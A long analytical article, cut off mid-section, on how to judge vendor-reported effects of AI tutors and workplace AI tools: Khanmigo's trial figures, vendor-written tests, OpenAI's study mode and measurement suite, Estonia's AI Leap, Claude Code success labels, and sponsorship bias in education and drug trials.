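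| School year | Intention-to-treat effect (SD) | Average share of terms in the sessions | Participation effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.020 | 84% | 0.024 |
| 2025–26 | 0.084 | 61% | 0.142 |
| Both together | 0.062 | 72% | 0.089 |

The headline range of 0.06 to 0.08 SD comes from the intention-to-treat column. The standard error for 2025–26 is 0.041, which gives a 95% interval from just above zero to about 0.16. The estimate for both years together is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the trial can't show that the second year was really better than the first.

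To find out why the effect was modest, the researchers needed Khan Academy's logs. Students in the assigned grades practised for about 30 minutes a week but mostly ignored the AI. In the second year, 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, yet the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The records covered only 563 students in 16 schools because Khanmigo's data for some schools were incomplete.

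The test scores don't show a clear effect of the AI either. The trial implies a gain of about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. The *PNAS* paper, which studied Khan Academy without an AI tutor, found 0.0047 on average and up to 0.0086 in classes that mastered skills efficiently. The trial randomised the whole package, so Khanmigo may have contributed, but a district should read the result mainly as evidence about structured maths practice.

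Message logs can keep a vendor from wrongly crediting a design change for a larger effect. Khanmigo began opening by default in January 2026, just before the last of the five terms that the trial measured. That term produced the largest estimate, 0.074 SD, but the logs show no matching rise in use. The differences between the five terms are also no larger than chance could produce.

### Where the 0.14 comes from

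In his Khan Academy post, Sal Khan calls 0.14 SD "the number I want to anchor on".

Schools take students out of remedial maths once their scores are high enough. The trial kept these students in the sample anyway, under a rule that Oreopoulos and Low call "once-in, always-in". By the final term, 40% of the sample had left the sessions. On average, students in the assigned grades spent 61% of their terms in the sessions during 2025–26. The researchers divided the intention-to-treat effect by that share:

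participation effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ participation rate = 0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14

The reasoning is that if students gain nothing from terms when they are not in the sessions, the whole average gain must come from the terms they attended. The gain per full year of attendance is therefore larger than the average.

The assumption that students get no benefit from the sessions after leaving them is weak. A student who learned fractions in the autumn, and left because of it, has probably not forgotten them all by May. If the terms after leaving still carry a benefit of 0.05 SD, the participation effect is (0.084 − 0.39 × 0.05) ÷ 0.61, or about 0.11. If the benefit lasts in full, the participation effect falls to 0.084, equal to the intention-to-treat effect. The paper accordingly states in a table note that the participation figure is an upper bound if students keep what they have gained.

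Khan writes that the researchers "isolated only the students who stayed" in the program for the whole second year, and that those using Khan Academy gained 0.14 SD compared with the control group. The researchers did not do this, and they explain at some length why it would have been a bad idea. If the tutor works, it helps students reach the score at which they leave the sessions, so those who remain are increasingly the ones it did not help. Comparing only the students who stayed would therefore be misleading, because the control group would still include students who would have responded well to the tutor.

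Among students still in the sessions, those in the assigned grades had started each term 0.088 SD behind the control group, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Despite this gap, the researchers also ran the comparison on only the students who stayed. The effect was still small, at 0.039 SD per term, almost identical to the 0.040 SD for all students.

This looks like an honest misreading. The paper's own conclusion refers loosely to an implied effect "among students who remained in the program", and near the top of his post Khan correctly describes 0.14 as the implied effect of a full year of active participation. But the misreading affects his next claim, that the figure might have been even higher if the students who left had stayed. The calculation starts from all the students, so the 0.14 already includes the results of those who left. The correction that the paper warns about would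 lower the figure.

Khan's preferred figure also comes from the better of the two years. The participation effect for both years together is 0.089 SD. Moving from 0.06 to 0.14 therefore means estimating the effect on participants instead of everyone offered the program, and then using only the second year instead of the whole trial. Khan favours the second year because delays had held back the first, which is a fair reason, but new customers will also have a first year.

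Still, 0.14 is a far better estimate than 0.26. It comes from a randomised comparison that counts students as participants if their school scheduled them for the sessions, however keen they were. It does not use Khan Academy's usage data.

### Which number a buyer needs

Khan has a reasonable case for wanting a participation effect. A student who leaves remedial maths because she has caught up is a success, and it seems perverse to let her later terms lower the program's average. A teacher deciding whether to put a child in the sessions next term wants to know what they do for children who attend.

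Districts can also change how much students take part, so a district that is ready to organise its schools to do this need not expect the low usage seen elsewhere. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a trial in India, cited by Khan, in which supervision raised use of Khan Academy from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week and maths scores by almost half a standard deviation. A trial of Zearn in a large Texas district found no effect in its first year. In the second year, the district required three lessons a week and the effect was about 0.11 standard deviations, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation, which thinks the requirement was the likely reason.

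But these trials support running the program well, not excluding non-participants from the calculation. A district that ran it well would have a larger intention-to-treat effect, because more of the students it had paid for would be using the product.

The case for the intention-to-treat effect is that it matches what a district pays for and gets. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, the licence cost about $15 per student per year, and some of those students left the sessions partway through. Schools also cancelled sessions for assemblies, tests and staff absences, as schools normally do. The estimate of 0.08 may even be too optimistic for a district that only hands out logins, because the Tennessee students practised in compulsory, supervised sessions, whereas the median American user of Khan Academy logs only a few hours a year.

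The intention-to-treat effect is the better starting point for deciding whether to buy, and 0.06 is a safer figure than 0.08 for a district that expects a slow start. The participation effect can be used to adjust this estimate for local conditions. If a district expects students to spend 90% of their terms in similar sessions, it can multiply 0.14 by 0.9 and plan for about 0.13 SD. If it expects 30%, the same calculation gives about 0.04. Both figures will be somewhat wrong if students keep their gains after leaving, but they are much closer than using 0.14 for everybody.

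Oreopoulos and Low write that 0.14 SD approaches half the annual gain from intensive human tutoring, which averages about 0.3 SD. The intention-to-treat effect of 0.08 SD is closer to a quarter of that gain. A buyer who compares one product's participation effect with another's intention-to-treat effect will tend to favour the vendor that chose the larger figure.

If a figure covers only students who used the product as recommended, multiplying it by their share of all students does not fully correct it. A district could multiply the 0.26 by the 4.7% of students who reached the threshold and get 0.012 SD. That accounts for the students who were left out, but the 0.26 still contains an unknown amount of the difference that heavy users would have shown anyway. A district can learn its own participation rate from its timetables, but it needs a comparison group, set up before the software arrives,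 to learn how far ahead the heavy users would have been without the product.

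## Outcome measures that the vendor writes, scores or hosts

A study that counts every student a district paid for can still mislead if its outcome measure favours the product. The Khanmigo trial avoided this problem because Hamilton County gives the MAP Growth test to all its students anyway. In many other studies, the vendor writes, scores or hosts the test.

A vendor might write the questions, for example by ending a fractions course with its own fractions quiz. It might use its AI model to mark the answers, or to judge from a student's chats whether the student learned anything. Or students might take the test inside the product, where the vendor controls what appears on the screen and stores the results. A test can depend on the vendor in some of these ways but not others. If a chatbot delivers a critical-thinking test from an outside publisher, the vendor has no influence over the questions,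 but only the vendor knows how many students started the test and gave up.

### Tests written for the product

A *non-independent measure* is a test or score made by someone with a stake in the product or the study. In *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) compared these measures with independent ones, using 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies reviewed by the What Works Clearinghouse. According to EdCentral, a British education site, Wolf and Harbatkin sorted the measures into four types. The non-independent tests were made by either the program's developer or the study's authors. The independent tests were either broad, covering a whole subject, or narrow, covering one part of it.

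Effects were larger on average on the non-independent measures. Study quality, how schools ran the programs and the kinds of students involved did not explain the difference. The most useful comparison comes from the 67 studies that used both kinds of measure, because the students, teachers and program are the same and only the test differs. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports that, within a single study, the non-independent measure gave an effect 0.24 to 0.32 SD larger.

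That is a very big gap by the standards of education research, where Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD. A program with no effect on independent test scores could still have a "large" effect on its maker's test.

Wolf and Harbatkin also concluded that the two kinds of test overlap only slightly in what they measure. They questioned whether schools that are responsible for results on independent measures should choose programs by non-independent ones. The Clearinghouse does not pick studies at random, so the gap across all education research could be larger or smaller.

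Gilbert and Soland tried to explain the gap by looking at individual test questions, using data on 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on tests that researchers had developed for the study. Most of this difference comes from comparisons between studies, which are less reliable than comparisons within one study.

A program that improves a general skill such as vocabulary should raise scores by similar amounts on every question. But some questions move much more than others, and this unevenness was about twice as great on the researchers' own tests as on other tests. In one 24-word vocabulary test, the word "settle" showed an effect of more than 3 SD, while the test as a whole showed about 0.5. If the overall effect were a simple average, the other 23 words would have averaged less than 0.4. The program reportedly had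 not taught "settle" directly, so a result like this is not necessarily a sign of teaching to the test.

Allowing for unevenness reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD. When Gilbert and Soland also allowed for the test's subject, the estimate fell to 0.08, with a standard error of 0.05, which is too imprecise for a firm conclusion. Their results best fit the explanation that researchers try to choose questions that match what they teach, but only partly succeed.

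This can happen without dishonesty or even a financial interest, since many of the researchers in these trials had no product to sell. A vendor's staff know their product just as well, and they also have a commercial reason to prefer the questions on which it does best.

### The case for a closely matched test

Vendors can fairly reply that a broad test may miss real learning. Suppose an AI tutor teaches fractions for six weeks and raises students' chance of answering a fractions question correctly from 50% to 75%. The state maths test has 40 questions, of which 4 are about fractions, so the average student gets one more question right. If scores on that test have an SD of 8 questions, the effect size is 0.125 SD. On a 20-question fractions test with an SD of 5, the average student gets 5 more questions right, an effect size of 1 SD.

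Both effect sizes are correct, and a small trial that used only the state test would probably have missed the improvement. A school that wants to know whether the tutor teaches fractions should use the fractions test.

Someone other than the vendor can write a fractions test, so the need for a test that matches what the product teaches is a weak reason to rely on the vendor's. Wolf and Harbatkin call such a test a narrow independent measure. If students do well on the vendor's fractions questions but badly on another publisher's, they may have learned the vendor's way of asking questions.

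Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the tests being narrow and how much from who wrote them. Wolf and Harbatkin could not separate the two because many studies do not include the researchers' or developers' tests, so readers cannot tell how much of the subject the tests cover. A vendor that defends its test as well matched should publish the questions, or at least let a district's maths teachers read them.

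Results on a vendor's own quiz are decent evidence that students learned what the product taught, but they are misleading when a buyer compares them with another product's results on a state test. A tutor that raises scores by 0.3 SD on its vendor's quiz may well be less effective than one that raises scores by 0.1 SD on a state test.

### OpenAI's study mode trial

Study mode is a setting in ChatGPT that guides students through a problem with questions and practice. In OpenAI's randomised study of it, the control group used ordinary resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews switched off. Two other groups had access to different versions of study mode and swapped versions between subjects. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes.

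The gain of about 15% in microeconomics was similar for both versions. Neuroscience scores were also higher than the control group's, but OpenAI did not find a statistically significant difference. OpenAI reported intention-to-treat effects, so the results include students who hardly used study mode. It also said that technical and onboarding problems had reduced study time in the neuroscience sessions. But schools have technical problems too, so a buyer should still consider the neuroscience result.

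The 15% gain is hard to compare with other studies' results because it is a percentage of the control group's score. If the control group averaged 60 out of 100, study mode would have added 9 points. That would be 0.6 standard deviations if the standard deviation were 15, but 0.3 if it were 30. In its announcement, OpenAI does not give an effect size or say who wrote the exams.

OpenAI concluded from the trial that exams taken soon after a short session miss too much, including whether gains last and whether students become more or less persistent. In March 2026 it announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for tracking students over months of ChatGPT use.

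*OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a short post on a Durham University site, argues that a company invites questions about its intentions when it has to invent a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI announced the suite alongside a mixed result on ordinary exams. But OpenAI has a point about lasting effects. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 strong causal studies and found that students do better while they have AI, but that the effects are mixed when they work without it.

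Nachez's *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* reports on three randomised trials that researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and other universities ran with 1,222 participants. After the researchers took the assistant away, people who had practised with GPT-5 succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had practised without it. The GPT-5 group was also nearly twice as likely to give up. Researchers who measured only performance during practice could have missed these differences.

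Such findings are a good reason to test students later and without AI, and ordinary assessments are enough for that. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, plans to use them this way in 2027. In one of the trials described in *EEF launches three landmark studies*, pupils will revise science with Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, or without AI, and take an unaided assessment one to two weeks later. Another will test what pupils remember of a biology topic after about three weeks.

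### What outsiders could check in the measurement suite

The suite, which OpenAI is developing with Tartu and Stanford, combines AI judgements of students' chats with tests and school records.

| Part | What it does | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in chats and label features such as engagement and error correction | A sample of whole chats, including parts the classifier passed over |
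| Quality graders | Score whether the student achieved the aim and whether ChatGPT taught well | The same chats and the grading instructions, so that teachers could mark them too |
| Longitudinal graders | Track changes in a student's persistence, engagement and study strategies | The same student's chats over several months |
| Third-party tests taken through ChatGPT | Measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory | The questions, the raw answers and a list of everyone asked to take the test |
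| Partner records, where available | Supply exam scores, classroom observations or attendance | The school's own files |

Partner records are the easiest part to check because the school already has them. The third-party tests are the next easiest, since an outsider could examine the questions without OpenAI's help. OpenAI describes these tests as validated, but a test validated on paper may work differently in a chat window, and the results can be misleading if discouraged students drop out before the final round. A school could reduce both problems by giving some students the same test on paper.

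The classifiers and graders depend most on OpenAI. Even if they were more accurate, they could not score a control group that studies from a textbook, because they only work on chats with ChatGPT. The graders can help compare two versions of ChatGPT, but a school needs a test that both groups can take to find out whether ChatGPT is better than a textbook.

Even a comparison of two versions can mislead if the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose half the students learn the material with either version. Version A has them explain their reasoning, so the grader correctly credits 90% of those who learned. Version B does not, and the grader credits only 60% of them. In both versions, the grader wrongly credits 10% of those who learned nothing. The results will show that 50% of students learned with version A and 35% with version B, a 15-point difference that comes entirely from what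 the students typed.

Teachers could check whether the grader favours one version of the product by marking a random sample of chats without knowing the grader's scores. Ideally, the sample would also include a later exam result for each student. Teachers would need to check each version separately, because a grader that agrees with them on average may still favour one version.

OpenAI also intends to use the suite to improve its models, and the suite includes system instructions that change how ChatGPT teaches. This is sensible product development, but it makes the graders less useful as evidence for buyers. If OpenAI keeps the changes that raise the graders' scores, some of those changes will raise scores without helping students, so scores could rise faster than learning. An outside exam that OpenAI does not use for tuning would show whether this had happened.

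OpenAI plans to release the suite publicly after validating it. Outsiders could then run the graders on chats they already hold and look for errors, but they would still need OpenAI's records to reproduce its results.

### Estonia

The largest test of the suite is in Estonia, where the national AI Leap programme gives upper secondary students a learning app based on ChatGPT. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, the programme covered all 154 upper secondary schools and roughly 20,000 students in its first year. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial that combines students' chat logs with standardised tests.

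Researchers at the University of Tartu helped OpenAI build the app, and the university is now leading the trial of it. The university's Centre for Ethics wrote the programme's risk assessment, which AI Leap describes as independent. Combining these roles is understandable in a small country, and people who know the app well may design a better trial. But researchers who helped build an app have a stake in its success, even if nobody pays them for a good result. If the Tartu researchers wrote a new test for the trial, it would be non-independent by Wolf and Harbatkin's definition.

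Stanford depends on OpenAI for data, although it did not build the app. When their partnership began in 2025, Stanford announced that OpenAI would share data from school classrooms so that Stanford researchers could study how ChatGPT affects learning. The SCALE Initiative, which runs Stanford's side of the partnership, also publishes the evidence review by Fesler and colleagues, and its faculty director, Susanna Loeb, co-wrote the review. The review's finding of mixed effects without AI does little to promote ChatGPT, but readers should know about the connection.

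OpenAI's Learning Lab brings in more universities, but its published findings so far are limited. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* describes a Bocconi University study that Alfonso Gambardella presented with OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The study found that AI improved the quality of students' work and that training in critical thinking made the work more original. The SCALE Initiative notes that the material it received gave no details of the sample or methods. The findings also don't show what the students could do without AI.

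The Estonian trial has not yet reported any learning results. According to Apolitical's case study, findings were due later in 2026. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Responsible AI in Education*, still had none, according to a detailed Korean summary, Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026). OpenAI's report did include a survey in which 182 respondents rated their satisfaction with the student app at an average of 3.07 out of 5.

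When the results come, low use may make them hard to interpret. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of the 20,000. If weekly users gained 0.2 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average effect would be less than 0.04 SD. The trial may also lack a control group without the app, because every student in the programme could use it from late January. It may instead have to compare different versions of the app, or different ways of using it. That would be useful to teachers but would not show whether Estonian students are better off with the app than without it.

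In *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) promises to publish the Estonian findings. According to the same post, its national projects, in countries including Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan and Jordan, begin as research partnerships that use OpenAI's suite for measuring learning. Governments are thus adopting the suite before anyone has published evidence that it works. Estonia planned to extend AI Leap to another 38,000 students in 2026, according to Eurydice, the European network on education systems.

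In that May post, OpenAI's "concrete signals of positive impact" included over a million students using an AI assistant in Jordan and 1.5 million prompts from educators in Kazakhstan. OpenAI's advice was much better by November. Park reports that the company now tells governments not to treat activated accounts, usage or satisfaction as evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. A government could apply that advice to the suite by making its own exams the main outcome and using the graders only to help explain the results.

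### Time saved at work

Companies that buy AI for their staff usually have no equivalent of a state test. They often rely on time saved:

time saved = time the task would have taken without AI − time it took with AI

The time a task takes with AI is fairly easy to record, but nobody observes how long the same task would have taken without it, so the user or the vendor's model usually has to estimate that time.

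OpenAI's education reports rely on users' estimates of the time they save. University educators in an early survey in Slovakia estimated that they saved around 5 hours a week, and 723 teachers in Estonia estimated an average of 1.8 hours. These estimates may be right, but to make them, teachers have to remember how long they used to spend on a task and imagine doing it that way again. People who find AI useful are also more likely to keep using it and to answer a survey about it.

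A randomised trial can estimate time saved by using a comparison group instead of a guess. The Education Endowment Foundation commissioned a trial of Aila, an AI lesson planner from the English public body Oak National Academy, and published the results as *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*. The National Foundation for Educational Research ran the trial with 464 teachers in 108 schools. Teachers in the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, 49 minutes less than the comparison group's 3 hours and 19 minutes.

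The teachers in this trial kept weekly diaries, so the figures still rely on self-reports, but they only had to record what they had done that week, not imagine a week without AI. The 49 minutes is also a cautious estimate for AI in general, because the comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila. It covers only lesson planning, while the Slovak and Estonian estimates cover a wider range of work, so the trial does not show that those estimates are too high. An outside evaluator was still able to measure time saved without the vendor's logs. Teachers also used Aila less as the ten weeks went on, which a survey in the first month would have missed.

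Studies can assess time savings on a far larger scale by using a vendor's model to estimate from conversations how long each task would have taken a person. METR, which evaluates AI models, has checked Claude's estimates of this kind. Vendors' models also estimate whether the work succeeded and what it was worth.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) defines and scores success for about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. A model judged from each transcript whether the user had succeeded. For "verified success", the transcript also had to contain firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved at least partial success 89% of the time, but verified success only 34% of the time. Either figure could be quoted truthfully, though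 they give very different impressions of the product.

Anthropic acknowledges that neither number shows whether anyone later used the code or threw it away, which it cannot see. It compared the model's labels with automatic records and found, for example, that over 90% of sessions labelled as writing or changing code had changed some. This is good evidence that the model can classify the kind of work people are doing, which is easier than judging the quality of that work.

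The study's main finding, that people who know their subject succeed more often, has a similar weakness. Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts used to judge success. Users may look more expert when a session goes smoothly, which would make the link between expertise and success seem stronger than it is. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but this does not remove the problem. An independent measure of expertise, such as years in the job, would help.

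Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. They are prices for the work requested, whether or not anyone uses the result, so a company that pays for Claude Code cannot treat them as savings.

### Activity and finished work

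More activity does not guarantee more finished work. Suppose an AI coding tool lets a software team make 300 code changes a month instead of 100, but the team's releases rise only from 10 to 15. The team's output has tripled if measured by code changes but has risen by half if measured by releases.

Some of the extra code may have improved each release, and some may not have reached users yet. But people still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and faster coding can leave more work waiting at those steps.

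Time saved on one task can also be lost on another. A program might save a doctor an hour of writing notes but add 40 minutes of checking them. A study that counts only the writing time will report an hour saved, when the doctor has gained 20 minutes. Whether patients benefit depends on how the doctor uses those 20 minutes.

Releases are also an imperfect measure, since a company can split one large release into three small ones. But they are much closer to what an employer wants than lines of code or a model's rating of a chat, and the employer can count them without asking the vendor. The same is true of patients seen, customer complaints resolved and contracts completed. An employer that records these for a few months before buying an AI product, and gives it to only some teams at first, can compare results before and after, and between teams, on a measure that the vendor did not write,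 score or host.

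## Whether studies tied to the vendor find larger effects

Vendors can influence which users a study counts and which test it uses. If they tend to use that influence in their favour, studies tied to vendors should report larger effects than other studies of the same products. Researchers call this the *sponsorship effect* and have looked for it mainly in education and medicine, where both kinds of study are common enough to compare.

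### Educational programs

In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared evaluations from the What Works Clearinghouse's collection. They classed a study as developer-commissioned if the program's developer conducted or paid for it.

The Hechinger Report described a 2019 draft of the paper, which covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. All tested reading or maths programs, and some dated back to 1984. A study counted as a developer study if the company that made or sold the program had an employee take part in the research or hired outside researchers to do it. By that definition, the Louisiana study of Amira is a developer study, and so is the *PNAS* paper on Khan Academy, which has two Khan Academy employees among its authors.

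On average, the developer studies in the draft reported benefits about 70% larger than the independent studies. For example, if independent studies averaged 0.10 SD, developer studies would average 0.17 SD.

Developers may have had better programs. A company that suspects its product is weak has little reason to pay for a rigorous trial. Suppose developers pay for studies of program A, which raises scores by 0.17 SD, while the government pays for studies of program B, which raises them by 0.10 SD. The developers' studies will find effects 70% larger even if everyone measures perfectly. But if both pay for studies of program A, those studies should find the same effect.

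The draft included 18 programs with both developer and independent studies, and the developers' studies still tended to report gains 80% higher. In the final paper, developer studies found effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same program. That figure accounts for other features of the studies and programs that could affect the results. According to the Hechinger Report, Wolf considered program type, students' ages and study size, among other things.

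Better programs therefore can't explain most of the gap, although 18 programs is a small sample. Luck may explain some of it. An independent team may be more likely to test a program after its developer has published an impressive result, and impressive results are usually partly due to luck. The independent result would then tend to be lower even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

Large public trials show what to expect when the developer doesn't control the evaluation. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 randomised trials with 1.2 million students in total. The Education Endowment Foundation had commissioned 82 of them, and the US government's National Center for Education Evaluation the other 59. Both funders appoint independent evaluators, require them to register their analysis in advance, and publish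 the findings whatever they are.

The average effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.04 SD with trials weighted by precision. Half the trials found 0.03 SD or less. The Khanmigo trial's overall result of 0.06 SD is therefore ordinary for a trial of this kind.

The difference between this average and the 0.26 SD from Khan Academy's 2022 study cannot all be attributed to bias, because the 141 trials tested different programs and their funders avoid outcome measures that match a program too closely. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest three reasons for the low average, none of which requires a biased sponsor: the research behind the programs may have been unreliable, the programs may have applied good research badly, or the trials may have been too imprecise to detect real benefits. The 95% interval was 0.30 SD wide on average, and 40% of the trials gave no useful evidence either way.

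The average effect in these trials, 0.06 SD, is more useful as a starting expectation. A vendor that reports 0.30 SD is claiming five times that, which is possible but gives a buyer reason to look closely at how the vendor got the number.

### Drug trials

Medicine has far more studies to compare. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four others for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research. The review covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers include more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

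Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Lundh's team also checked whether industry studies had more of the usual weaknesses. Reviewers of medical trials routinely rate how a trial assigned patients to groups, whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all the outcomes. Industry studies did no worse on any of these and did better at keeping people unaware of the treatment, so the usual ratings can't explain the gap. The same may be true in education, because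 Wolf and colleagues found their gap among studies in a government collection set up to identify good research.

Industry studies' conclusions were also less likely to agree with their own results. A buyer is therefore safer reading the results than the summary.

The review is still influential. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites its figure for favourable conclusions. But Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues point out in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* that research of this kind often compares trials that differ in more than their funding. For example, companies might pay for trials of the drugs they expect to do best.

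*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same rival drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

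Across all the drugs, effectiveness appeared 49% higher when a drug's maker sponsored the trial. On Oostrom's scale, that is an increase of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. Education researchers use a different scale, so the 0.17 isn't comparable with an effect on test scores. The result was similar when Oostrom adjusted for the time since a drug's approval, so lucky early results that later fade are unlikely to explain it.

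### What could explain the gap

Oostrom found that drug companies test more effective drugs and also choose weaker drugs for comparison. Both practices would make sponsored trials look better in a simple count like Cochrane's, but neither can explain the 49%, which comes from trials of the same drug against the same competitors. Such comparisons are rare in education because a program is usually compared with whatever the school was doing before, and a maths program will look better against worksheets than against another good maths program.

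Developers may also run their programs better than schools would on their own, because they know the product and can train teachers and fix problems quickly. The larger effect would then be real, but a district that buys the product without that help should not expect it.

The Education Endowment Foundation's trials provide a little evidence that studies tied to the vendor find larger effects. The Foundation funds *efficacy trials*, which test a program in ideal conditions, and *effectiveness trials*, which test it in more typical schools with less oversight from the developer. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found average effects of 0.05 SD in the efficacy trials and 0.01 SD in the effectiveness trials. Independent evaluators ran both kinds, and the Foundation published all the results, so biased analysis and missing trials are unlikely to explain the difference. But of the seven features compared,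 this was the only one with a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). If none of the seven mattered, there would still be about a 25% chance of at least one result that strong.

The choice of measure probably matters more in education than in medicine. The same programs show much larger effects on tests written by developers or researchers than on independent tests. Oostrom compared drugs on standard outcomes, so a sponsor's choice of measure can't explain the result in that study.

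Researchers can also wrongly drop people from the analysis. The Hechinger Report describes a developer study that excluded some students after they had been randomly assigned to the program's group. It also recounts an anecdote from reading specialist Timothy Shanahan about a study that left out struggling students who had not finished the program but kept similar students in the comparison group.

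Dropping struggling students from only the program's group can make an ineffective program appear to work. Suppose the program has no effect, and each group has 80 students who score 60 and 20 struggling students who score 40, so both groups average 56. If the researchers drop the 20 struggling students from the program's group, its average rises to 60. With a standard deviation of 16, the measured effect size is then 0.25.

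Oostrom tested whether sponsors designed their drug trials differently, for example by using other doses, longer trials or patients with more severe illness. Trials of the same pair of drugs had similar designs regardless of who paid for them, and adjusting for the differences barely changed the result. Sponsors may still have made choices that the data did not record. Most of the gap seems to come from unfavourable trials going unpublished, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that educational developers also hold back disappointing results.

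Buyers can use the average gap without knowing its cause. If all a buyer knows is that a developer's study reports 0.17 SD, dividing by 1.7 gives a reasonable guess of 0.10 SD for an independent study. The correction is crude because a correlation between sponsors and results can't show whether a particular study is biased. The *PNAS* paper estimated a gain of only 0.031 SD for classes with typical use. Cutting that to 0.018 SD just because the paper counts as a developer study would make little sense, since its design already removes some of the bias in earlier studies.

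### Separating money from control

Most of this research puts several kinds of ties to the sponsor in one category. Wolf and colleagues group studies by a developer's own staff with studies by outside researchers whom the developer paid. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if its maker funded the trial, employed an author, or was named in the authors' acknowledgements or conflicts of interest, or if the data came from the maker's website. The Khanmigo trial would probably count as independent under Wolf's definition, although its findings on how students used the tutor depend on Khan Academy's records.

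Money and control of the data also tend to go together. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 influential trials. Industry was the only funder of 303 of them. Company analysts did all the analysis in 37% of those trials, compared with 4% of the others. Only one of the 303 had made its data available to outsiders, compared with 15 of the other 297. (Trials with only industry funding were better at publishing their protocols, at 92% against 72%.)

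Of the trials with only industry funding, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that combined industry money with other sources. Both figures are probably higher than the figure for trials in general, since doctors may be more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works. The difference between the two groups could come from the money, the company's analysts or the closed data.

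Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) made the best attempt to separate these influences, in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*. They combined eight earlier studies, covering 2,725 trials, that had compared trials within the same meta-analysis. A meta-analysis pools trials of similar treatments, so this is a fairer comparison than Cochrane's. Overall, they found no clear link between commercial funding and the size of the effect.

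Dividing the eight studies into two groups, as planned in advance, changed the answer. In studies that looked only at whether a company had paid, commercially funded trials reported effects about 6% less favourable, a difference that chance could easily explain. In studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial, high-risk trials exaggerated effects by 12%. For example, if other trials found that a drug reduced the odds of a relapse by 20%, high-risk trials would typically find a reduction of about 30%.

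This suggests that a company's control over a trial matters more than its funding. But the two groups contained different studies, so they may differ in other ways, and the researchers say that others need to confirm the result. Preliminary figures from COMFIT, a larger project by some of the same researchers, however, link commercial funding itself to effects about 10% more favourable, though they are based on only about a fifth of the project's data.

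Sponsored studies don't always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal tests of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. Yet the conclusions were favourable in 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of the 28 others. One possible explanation for the smaller effects is that companies use animal studies to decide whether a drug merits expensive trials in people, so an exaggerated result could cost them a lot of money.

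### Epic's predictions and outside tests

Few AI products have enough studies for a comparison like Wolf's or Oostrom's. One exception is a set of machine-learning models offered to hospitals by Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients. The models predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

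Studies of these models usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

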